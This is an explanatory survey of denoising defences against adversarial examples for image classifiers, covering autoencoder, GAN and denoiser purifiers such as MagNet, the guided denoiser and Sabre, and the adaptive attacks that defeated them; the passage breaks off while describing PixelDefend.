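# Denoising defences against adversarial examples, from autoencoders to diffusion models, and the adaptive attacks on them

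## What a denoising defence is and how it is tested

A denoising defence protects an ordinary image classifier by first passing every image through a second learned model, the purifier, which is meant to remove whatever an attacker has added. Since 2014 researchers have built purifiers from autoencoders, several kinds of image generator and, most recently, diffusion models. These defences are hard to evaluate because a purifier can stop nearly all attacks designed without taking it into account and still fail against one designed to defeat it.

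### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Defences are usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. By changing each number by at most 8, an attacker can make an ordinary network mislabel a photograph of a horse that a person will usually still recognise. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, includes for comparison a conventionally trained network that labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% after a standard attack within that limit.

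The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. An l-infinity budget caps the change to each single value. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a cap of 8 levels becomes 8/255. An l2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), usually at 0.5 on CIFAR-10. An attacker with that budget could change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 levels, or change a single number by half its range. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget, so robust accuracies under the two budgets are not comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the leaderboard's defended CIFAR-10 models, using a different set of models for each budget, and reported 53.44% at l-infinity 8/255 and 76.36% at l2 0.5.

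Neither budget describes a realistic attacker very well, since a real attacker might rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the budgets because they are precise enough to test a claim against, and because a system that fails within them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attack.

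The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the perturbation allowed. A white-box attacker knows all the parameters of both the classifier and the purifier. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier's parameters and that a purifier is in use, but not the purifier's parameters. A black-box attacker knows no parameters and can at most submit images and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should assume the attacker has full knowledge, because an algorithm does not stay secret (Kerckhoffs' principle, from cryptography). They allow small secrets if the defender can replace them easily and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A purifier's weights seem a poor secret by this test, since replacing them means training another model, so a grey-box result is weaker evidence than a white-box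 one.

### How an attack searches, and what robust accuracy means

The basic white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let $g$ be the classifier, $x$ the original image, $y$ its true label, $L$ a loss that is large when the classifier is wrong, and $B$ the set of all images within the budget around $x$. The attack starts at a random point $x_0$ in $B$ and, for an l-infinity budget, repeats

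$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(g(x_i), y))\big).$$

For each of the 3,072 numbers, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign keeps only "up" or "down", $\alpha$ sets the step size (for example, 2/255), and the projection clips each value to within 8/255 of the original. For an l2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks the perturbation to length 0.5 if it is longer.

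Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main evidence for treating PGD as a serious test. For five images from each of their datasets, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

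Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image counts as safe if the attack found no adversarial example for it, even if the attack missed one that exists. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a stronger attack could lower it.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to cross-entropy, the usual loss function. Multiplying a classifier's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause the second kind of failure. Every decision stays the same, but the probability of the top class goes to 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to step in. On one published CIFAR-10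 model, Croce and Hein found zeros in almost every coordinate of the gradient. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD work much better.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search on a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
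- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries out square-shaped changes in up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the difference exceeded 10%.

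They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and its figures, like those from any attack, are upper bounds on robust accuracy. For example, an add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, raised the AutoAttack figure of the leading network on RobustBench from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that allowed for the add-on's effect on the gradients then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without the add-on. Bunzel's tables, from July 2026, still give 75.28% as the record.

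### The purifier and the manifold argument

The defended system is $g(f(x))$, where the purifier $f$ processes the image $x$ before the classifier $g$ labels it. The classifier needs no retraining, so one purifier can in principle serve any classifier for the same kind of image. The purifier also learns from natural images alone, so nobody has to decide in advance which attack or budget it should withstand.

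The earliest purifiers were autoencoders. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|f(x)-x\|^2$ over natural images $x$, where $f(x)$ is the rebuilt image. Because the list is too short to hold an arbitrary image, the network has to use regularities that natural images share. A denoising autoencoder is trained on a harder task, recovering the clean $x$ from $x$ plus random noise.

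The usual reason for expecting this to stop attacks is geometric. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values look like static. Natural images occupy a thin, curved region of that space, called the data manifold, and a small perturbation generally pushes an image off it. A purifier that has learnt the region's shape should move the image back to a nearby natural one, removing the perturbation.

This argument covers only perturbations that leave the manifold, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the manifold were a flat 100-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space. The best purifier would then be the projection onto that subspace, which deletes the part of a perturbation at right angles to the subspace and keeps the part along it. Random noise is mostly at right angles to the subspace, so only about 18% of its length (the square root of 100/3,072) gets through. But an attacker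 can choose a perturbation that lies entirely along the subspace, which the projection leaves unchanged. To conclude that $g(f(x))$ is safe, one also needs $g$ to be stable along the manifold within the distance that the budget allows, and training a good purifier does nothing to ensure that.

### Denoising and the score

For Gaussian noise there is an exact account of what an ideal denoiser does, and most of the later purifiers rest on it. Take a natural image $x$, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, and call the result $z$. Let $p_\sigma$ be the probability density of such noisy images. The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error returns the average of all clean images that could have produced $z$, weighted by how probable each one is. That average satisfies

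$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z] = z + \sigma^2 \,\nabla_z \log p_\sigma(z).$$

The gradient on the right, called the score, points in the direction in which the probability density of noisy images increases fastest. The best denoiser therefore returns the noisy input plus $\sigma^2$ times the score. This result is called Tweedie's formula. The proof starts from the density $p_\sigma(z)$, which is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean image. Differentiating a bump centred on $x$ multiplies it by $(x-z)/\sigma^2$. Averaging over the bumps gives $\nabla p_\sigma(z) = p_\sigma(z)\,(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]-z)/\sigma^2$, and dividing by $p_\sigma(z)$ and rearranging gives the formula.

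Training a network to remove Gaussian noise therefore also trains it to estimate the score, without an explicit model of the probability of an image. The formula also makes the manifold argument quantitative. If the data vary along some direction like a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the ideal denoiser multiplies that component of the input by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the denoiser keeps 99% of the component along a direction in which images vary a lot ($s = 1$), and 1% along a direction in which they hardly vary ($s = 0.01$). The same factors apply to an adversarial perturbation, so any part of it that lies along directions of large natural variation passes through almost intact.

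$D$ is the best denoiser on average over natural images with Gaussian noise added. A trained network approximates $D$ because it is trained on samples from that distribution, and nothing forces it to be accurate on other inputs. The formula therefore does not guarantee that denoising undoes attacks.

An attacker deliberately chooses perturbations unlike the noise used in training. Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of about $55\sigma$ (the square root of 3,072 is 55.4), but its component along any one fixed direction is typically only about $\sigma$. An attacker with the same total length can put all of it in the single most damaging direction. Training noise would produce that perturbation only as a 55-standard-deviation event, so $D$ is never trained on it. Even a perfect $D$ could leave an image misclassified, since a small squared error is compatible with a wrong label.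 Its output can be an average of several plausible clean images, which may lie on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary or be a blur unlike anything $g$ was trained on.

### Adaptive attacks

The test result depends on which loss the attacker maximises. An attacker who ignores the purifier picks the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that maximises $L(g(x+\delta),y)$. That perturbation exploits peculiarities of $g$, many of them in directions where natural images hardly vary, and a reasonable purifier removes much of it. Accuracy recovers and the defence appears to work. An attacker who accounts for the purifier instead maximises $L(g(f(x+\delta)),y)$, the loss of the full system.

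PGD can do this without modification. By the chain rule, the gradient of the combined loss is the classifier's gradient at the purified image, multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of $f$ (the table of how each output value responds to each input value). In the flat example above, the Jacobian is the projection, so the gradient lies inside the subspace. Under an l2 budget, each step therefore changes only the part of the perturbation that survives purification.

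An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the whole of it. Carlini and colleagues regard tests against non-adaptive attacks as having "very limited utility", because existing attacks with default settings were tuned on earlier defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues make it a rule to include every component of the defence in the attack if at all possible, especially pre-processing.

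Purifiers often make useful gradients hard to compute. Some contain steps without a usable derivative, some add fresh randomness on each run, and some run for so many steps that the gradient becomes inaccurate or takes too much computation. The gradients are then called obfuscated, and PGD fails even though just as many adversarial examples exist as before. The standard workarounds are to replace the purifier with a simple function, such as the identity, when computing gradients (BPDA) and to average gradients over many random runs (EOT).

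A defence that survives an adaptive attack in its own paper may still not be robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using well-known tools. Typically, the original evaluation had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so how far to trust a purifier's reported robust accuracy depends on how much effort went into breaking it.

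### Adversarial training, the standard of comparison

The main rival to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier instead of its input. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(g_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $S$ for the perturbations within the budget. In practice PGD attacks each batch of training images, and the network then learns from the attacked versions. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% against their strongest attacks in 2017, and RobustBench now gives 44.04% for it. Few defences of that period have lost so little on re-examination.

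The best current result at 8/255 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. On RobustBench, their network scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first in June 2026. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images, so this line of work also relies on generative models, but only during training. Because training runs a ten-step attack on every batch, each iteration takes about nine times as much computation as usual, and the whole run took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's models at this budget score on average 7.6 percentage points lower on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The protection is also tied to the set $S$ chosen for training,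 a dependence that purifiers should avoid.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that the approach's robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however large the network and the dataset. Human volunteers in a small study also scored near 90%, and in roughly a tenth of cases the attack had altered the image so much that its original label no longer fitted. The perturbation budget of 8/255 is the same for every defence on this benchmark, so if a purifier's published robust accuracy is well above 90%, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than real robustness.

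## Denoisers that work in one pass: MagNet and the guided denoiser

The earliest purifiers are networks that restore an image in a single forward pass. These networks are differentiable, so an attacker who knows the parameters can run a standard gradient attack through the purifier and classifier together. Researchers found this in the first experiments with such purifiers, in 2014. The two best-known designs of 2017 were MagNet and the guided denoiser. MagNet relied on keeping the purifier's parameters secret, and the guided denoiser was tested only against attacks computed without it.

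### The first autoencoder experiments

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, put autoencoders in front of four small classifiers of handwritten digits. The digits came from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. Their attack had no fixed budget. It looked for a small perturbation $r$ that makes the classifier $g$ output a chosen wrong label $l$, by minimising

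$$c\,\|r\|_2 + L(g(x+r),\, l),$$

where the constant $c$ sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. Gu and Rigazio tuned $c$ so that the attack fooled each classifier on at least 99% of images with as little total distortion as possible. Accuracy under such an attack is near zero by construction, and the measure of robustness is the distortion that the attack needs. The four undefended classifiers required an average of 0.084 to 0.098 on the paper's scale.

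The autoencoder had layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units. Gu and Rigazio trained it to turn adversarial images back into the originals and to leave clean images as they were. On new adversarial images made against the classifiers alone, it cut the error rate from about 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when it had learnt from attacks on a different classifier. A denoising autoencoder trained only on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 did nearly as well, with error rates between 4.9% and 11.5%. A mild Gaussian blur left error rates between 43.5% and 68.3%.

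Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network. The attack worked again, with an average distortion of only 0.038 to 0.051. Adding the autoencoder had made the convolutional classifier much easier to fool, lowering the average distortion needed from 0.095 to 0.038.

An ideal projection onto a flat manifold could not make the combined system easier to fool than the bare classifier. It leaves clean images unchanged and never lengthens a perturbation, so any perturbation that fools the combined system would, once projected, also fool the bare classifier at the same length or less. The trained autoencoders almost certainly either lengthened some perturbations or rebuilt clean images closer to a decision boundary. Gu and Rigazio suspected that an autoencoder trained without knowledge of the classification task has extra "blind-spots" for that task.

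They concluded that an attacker can always backpropagate the error through added pre-processing. They instead dropped the purifier and trained the classifier with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to its input. The required distortion rose modestly, to between 0.102 and 0.107, but the attack still succeeded on every image.

### MagNet: detectors, a reformer and secret parameters

Meng and Chen (2017) designed MagNet to defend against grey-box attacks, accepting that a white-box attacker would defeat it. MagNet trains on natural images alone and does not modify the classifier. It rejects inputs that lie far from the data manifold and repairs those that lie close to it.

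To judge the distance, a detector measures how badly an autoencoder $ae$ reconstructs the input:

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2.$$

The autoencoder returns natural images almost unchanged because they resemble its training data, but it alters strange images. MagNet rejects any input whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold on clean validation images so that a detector wrongly rejects at most 0.1% of them on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

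Reconstruction error misses small perturbations, so on CIFAR-10 MagNet also uses detectors that consult the classifier. A clean image and its reconstruction should receive nearly the same prediction. An adversarial image often loses its wrong label on reconstruction, even when the pixels change little. MagNet therefore compares the class probabilities before reconstruction, $p = g(x)$, with those after it, $q = g(ae(x))$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

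$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree exactly and largest when they give probability to entirely different classes. A very confident classifier makes the comparison uninformative, because it gives the top class a probability close to 1 both times and the divergence is almost zero. Meng and Chen avoided this by dividing the classifier's scores by 10 in one detector and by 40 in another before turning them into probabilities. Each detector may wrongly reject up to 1% of clean images.

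An input that passes every detector goes to the reformer, an autoencoder whose output replaces the image. The CIFAR-10 reformer has only three layers of 3-by-3 filters. It never reduces the resolution, so it doesn't compress the image as autoencoders usually do, and it could simply copy its input. Meng and Chen discouraged copying by adding Gaussian noise during training (standard deviation 0.025, or about 6 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale).

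MagNet did very well against attacks computed on the classifier alone. On MNIST it scored above 99% on nine of ten attacks and 92.0% on the tenth. On CIFAR-10 its scores ranged from 76.3% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. The hardest attacks used a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had published earlier. It searches for the smallest perturbation at which a wrong class outscores the right one by a chosen margin, called the confidence. Its l2 version reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.0%, and MagNet raised the score to 93.7%. MagNet's scores count a rejected adversarial image as a success, so they are not robust accuracies in the usual sense.

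The detectors and the reformer compensated for each other's weaknesses. As Meng and Chen raised the attack's confidence, the perturbations grew, so the reformer repaired fewer images but the detectors caught more. At intermediate confidence neither worked at its best, but their combined score on CIFAR-10 stayed above 80%.

None of this helped once the attacker could differentiate through the reformer: every adversarial example computed that way fooled it. For an answer, Meng and Chen borrowed the idea of a secret key from cryptography. They trained eight autoencoders and had MagNet pick one at random as the reformer. To make the eight differ, they added a term to the training loss that rewards each for departing from the average output:

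$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{MSE}\Big(ae_i(x),\, \tfrac18 \sum_{j=1}^{8} ae_j(x)\Big), \qquad \alpha = 0.2,$$

where MSE stands for the mean squared error. An attacker who cannot predict the choice would have to find a perturbation that works against all eight.

In the test, the attacker had the parameters of one autoencoder and computed adversarial CIFAR-10 images against it. Accuracy was 0.0% or 0.1% when MagNet used that same autoencoder, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when it used any other. With the autoencoder chosen at random, accuracy was about 81%, the figure claimed for the grey-box setting.

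The 81% is an average over eight equally likely cases, seven at about 92.5%, where the attacker guesses the wrong autoencoder, and one at zero, where the guess is right. The claim therefore depends on the high figures for mismatched autoencoders, which came from an undemanding attack. Meng and Chen set the attack's confidence to zero, so it searched only for the point where a wrong class scores the same as the right one. An image that has barely crossed a decision boundary can easily end up back on the correct side when a slightly different autoencoder processes it. They chose this setting because the attack code could handle only one network, which meant removing the detectors, and the detectors are there to catch high-confidence images. But they never tried attacking several autoencoders at once, although by their own argument a serious attacker would. They did warn that the good results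 might reflect weak attacks.

### Attacking MagNet by training copies of it

Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, carried out the missing attack. A grey-box attacker knows how the defender trained the purifier and can repeat the training. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own to serve as reformers and detectors, separate from the 16 that the defender would use. They then searched for one image $x'$ near the original $x$ that would pass all their detectors and receive a chosen wrong label $t$ after any of their reformers. That meant minimising

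$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell_c(x') + d\,\ell_d(x'),$$

with a classifier loss and a detector loss

$$\ell_c(x') = \sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad \ell_d(x') = \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big).$$

Here $R_j$ is a reformer, $Z(\cdot)_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$ before conversion to a probability, $D_j$ is the quantity a detector measures, and $\tau_j$ is that detector's threshold. A term of $\ell_c$ keeps falling until the target class leads every other class by $\kappa$. A term of $\ell_d$ is zero once the image passes that detector. A binary search over $c$ and $d$ finds weights that meet both conditions with a small perturbation.

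To leave some margin, Carlini and Wagner also set $\kappa$ to 1 instead of 0 and made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. After 10,000 steps of gradient descent, they tested the images on the defender's MagNet, whose parameters they had not used in the search.

Carlini and Wagner's adversarial images against MagNet received the chosen wrong label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The average l2 length of the perturbations needed rose from 1.64 for the undefended classifier to 2.25 with MagNet on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The 0.45 average is below the l2 budget of 0.5 that later benchmarks use. Forcing any wrong label would have taken less distortion than forcing a particular one. Carlini and Wagner didn't tune the number of autoencoders or the margins, and they expected tuning to shrink the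 perturbations further.

For MNIST, Carlini and Wagner used Meng and Chen's own implementation of MagNet and trained the models themselves. The published code lacked the CIFAR-10 version, so they had to rebuild it from its description, and a defender could object to the CIFAR-10 results on that ground.

The attack transfers because all these autoencoders learn the same task from the same images. They start from different random parameters, and a perturbation aimed at one autoencoder can depend on its particular starting point. A perturbation that works against 32 of them mostly has to exploit what they have in common, which the defender's autoencoders also share. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gave very little protection. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims grey-box robustness test it with adversarial examples made on a copy of the defence.

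### APE-GAN: a purifier that enlarged the perturbation

Carlini and Wagner tested a similar purifier from 2017, APE-GAN, in the same paper. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. APE-GAN's generator starts from an adversarial image instead of the usual random numbers and learns to output an image that passes for clean. Its developers trained it on adversarial examples from a single-step attack and claimed that it also stopped stronger attacks.

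This time Carlini and Wagner needed no copies. They put the generator $G$ into the loss of their standard attack, replacing $Z(x')$ with $Z(G(x'))$, and succeeded on every image. The required distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. (The starting values differ from those for MagNet, so the two defences can't be ranked by these figures.)

They then compared distances before and after purification. The adversarial images were on average 4.3 from the originals, and the purified versions were 5.8 away. Both numbers exceed the average distortions just given, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the ratio is more informative than the values. The generator had moved the images about a third further from the originals, and in the sample pictures faint lines in the adversarial image were stronger after purification. This directly shows the lengthening of perturbations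 that Gu and Rigazio's results had only suggested. APE-GAN had learnt to reduce the perturbations it was trained on, but an attacker could find others that it enlarged.

Carlini and Wagner estimated that MagNet, APE-GAN and a third defence, which adds noise during training, increased the distortion an attack needs by roughly 30%. This is a loose average, since the figures for MagNet and APE-GAN range from 6% to 67%. Unlike the autoencoders of 2014, these two did make attacks somewhat harder, but by far less than their original tests had suggested.

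### Error amplification and the guided denoiser

Liao, Liang and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They developed their denoiser, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), after the standard training loss failed.

Liao and colleagues first tried a convolutional denoising autoencoder, but its narrow middle layer lost so much fine detail that accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. They then used a U-Net, which also shrinks the image and enlarges it again, but has extra connections that carry detail from each shrinking stage directly to the enlarging stage of the same resolution. They trained it to predict the perturbation instead of the whole image. Subtracting this prediction from the input restores the image, so the network doesn't have to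 reconstruct the unchanged detail. With these changes, accuracy on clean images recovered to 75.3%.

The U-Net also cut the average pixel error by 62% on images with perturbations of up to 16/255, compared with 18% for the autoencoder. But the classifier labelled only 13.8% of these images correctly after the U-Net had denoised them, compared with 14.4% with no defence and 36.7% with the autoencoder.

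To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the remaining perturbation through the classifier. For each layer $l$ they computed the relative change in its output,

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|},$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\hat{x}$ is the denoised one and $f_l$ is the classifier up to layer $l$. Averaged over 30 images, the change was small at the input and grew from layer to layer. At the top it was close to the change that the untreated adversarial image caused, and much greater than the change from random noise. Liao and colleagues called this error amplification.

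Let $r = \hat{x} - x$ be what remains of the perturbation after denoising. In a linear approximation, it changes the output of layer $l$ by $J_l\, r$, where $J_l$ is the Jacobian of the classifier up to that layer. The attacker chose a perturbation that $J_l$ magnifies strongly. A loss on pixels penalises the length of $r$ regardless of its direction, so a denoiser can remove most of the perturbation and still leave the part that $J_l$ magnifies most.

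Their solution was to train the same U-Net on the classifier's response instead of on pixels:

$$\text{loss} = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1.$$

The classifier's parameters stay fixed. In one version, $f_l$ is the output of the last convolutional layer; in another, it is the logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities. A third version drops the comparison with the clean image and uses the ordinary classification loss, which requires the true labels.

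Liao and colleagues trained their purifier on 30,000 ImageNet photographs, each attacked in seven ways, with between one and eight gradient steps against three known networks. The purifier therefore lacked MagNet's advantage of not learning from particular attacks. It needed only a fraction of the data used by ensemble adversarial training, a rival method that trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against several other networks.

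The table gives the accuracies Liao and colleagues reported for the test they called white-box, with Inception v3 as the classifier. The attacks took one or four gradient steps.

| Defence | Clean images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| U-Net trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% |
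| U-Net trained on features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| U-Net trained on logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| U-Net trained on labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The logit version scored 75.1% and 72.2% on attacks made against Inception v4, a network not used in training. It also protected a different classifier, a ResNet, almost as well as a denoiser trained for that ResNet. When Liao and colleagues left 250 of the 1,000 classes out of training, the denoiser still protected images of those classes, scoring 73.9% and 65.7% in the white-box test.

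The restored images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. Liao and colleagues found that the denoiser removed much of the perturbation but also added a new one that pushed the classifier towards the right answer, and they called it an "anti-adversarial transformer". This finding is consistent with the loss, which doesn't penalise noise that the classifier ignores. It is hard to reconcile with the manifold argument, because the denoiser wasn't returning images to the region of natural photographs. The denoiser succeeded partly by exploiting the classifier's sensitivity to small patterns, which attackers also exploit.

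A version of the guided denoiser trained on features won the defence track of a competition that Google Brain organised at the NIPS conference in 2017. It placed first of 107 teams with a normalised score of 0.953, and the runner-up scored 0.924. The organisers tested each defence against all the submitted attacks, 91 designed to cause any wrong label and 65 designed to cause a particular one, on 5,000 images that the teams had not seen. The winning entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two of the classifiers had already undergone ensemble adversarial training, so the result was not due to the denoisers alone. The competitors who wrote the attacks did not have the denoisers' parameters.

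### Two tests called white-box

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini attacked the guided denoiser using the code and trained models its developers had released. They ran unmodified PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255, the smaller of the two in the original tests. Their targeted attacks produced the chosen wrong label every time. They also note that Uesato and colleagues had already found the denoiser ineffective.

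Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2% accuracy at the same budget, also in a test called "white-box", but their attacks computed gradients through the classifier without the denoiser. They called an attack white-box if the attacker knew the classifier. Their attacks raised the loss of Inception v3, alone or together with two other undefended networks, and the denoiser then processed the finished images. Athalye and Carlini computed gradients through the denoiser and classifier together to raise their combined loss.

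Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that the attacks they tested would properly be called "oblivious attacks", a term from earlier work by Carlini and Wagner. Athalye and Carlini reply that the term was meant for an extremely weak attacker, useful only for showing that some defences fail even against it, and that many published defences already withstand such attacks. The results without a defence also show that the original attacks were mild. An undefended ImageNet classifier normally drops to about 0% accuracy under a full PGD attack at 4/255, but under the original attacks it still labelled 14.4% of images correctly at four times that budget.

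This break involved no obfuscated gradients. The denoiser is deterministic and differentiable, so the standard attack would have worked from the start with the right loss. Many adversarial perturbations remained because of how the denoiser was trained. The guided loss makes $J_l\, r$ small for the residues that the training attacks leave behind. An attacker can still use the trained denoiser's gradient to choose a perturbation whose residue lies in a sensitive direction.

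Liao and colleagues argued that white-box attacks are unlikely in practice and that black-box results matter more. Athalye and Carlini didn't test the denoiser against black-box attacks. They replied that even a black-box attacker may know a defence is in place, and that in their experience defences that fail in one setting tend to fail in the other. MagNet gives a more specific reason to doubt the denoiser's black-box results. The guided denoiser trains on 30,000 public photographs with six graphics processors, so an attacker could probably train copies of it and attack those. The high scores on Inception v4 examples don't measure resistance to that attack, because those examples were made without a denoiser.

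Athalye and Carlini's paper also covers Pixel Deflection, a defence that replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. The replacement step has no usable derivative, so they used BPDA. Accuracy again fell to 0%. They obtained their target label for 97% of images, counting an image only if it received that label in at least nine of ten random runs.

### Sabre, a reconstruction defence from 2024

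By 2020 nearly every defence paper included some adaptive attack, but Sabre shows that this change in practice was not enough to keep a later purifier from being broken in this way. Sabre filters the frequency components of an image and reconstructs the image from what remains. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted it for 2024.

In May of that year, Carlini argued in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) that some of the paper's claims were mathematically impossible and that its own figures contained evidence of a faulty evaluation. The accompanying technical paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), traces the fault to a bug in the evaluation code that obfuscated the gradients. When Carlini corrected one line, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

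Sabre's developers responded with a new component that their published paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in it and attacked the revised defence after changing one more line.

A programming error is a different kind of failure from MagNet's reliance on secret parameters or the guided denoiser's choice of attack. One case is not enough to tell how common such errors are, but it shows that a published adaptive evaluation can rest on a gradient that nobody checked. Sabre's developers had also compared it with ME-Net, a similar defence that deletes random pixels and fills them in again. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken ME-Net and twelve other defences four years earlier.

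## Purifiers that search or sample: PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and Langevin dynamics

A purifier that restores an image in a single forward pass gives an attacker usable gradients. From 2017 onwards, researchers also built purifiers that use a generative model (a model of what natural images look like) many times for each input. Some search for a plausible image close to the input, and others take many small, noisy steps towards more probable images. Ordinary PGD often fails on these purifiers because their gradients are obfuscated, and several developers took that failure as evidence of robustness. Attackers then found substitutes for the gradients that took little compute.

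### PixelDefend: a greedy search for a more probable image

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, began by testing the manifold argument. They used PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, which takes the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in a fixed order and predicts each from the ones before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Each factor is a list of 256 probabilities, one for every level the value could take. Adversarial images with changes of up to 8 levels generally had lower probabilities under this model than clean ones. So did images with random noise of the same size, though the classifier still labelled 87% of them correctly. A low probability therefore shows only that something has disturbed an image. The attacks in this test were also not designed to keep the probability high.

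The purifier looks for the most probable image $x^*$ near the input $x$:

$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

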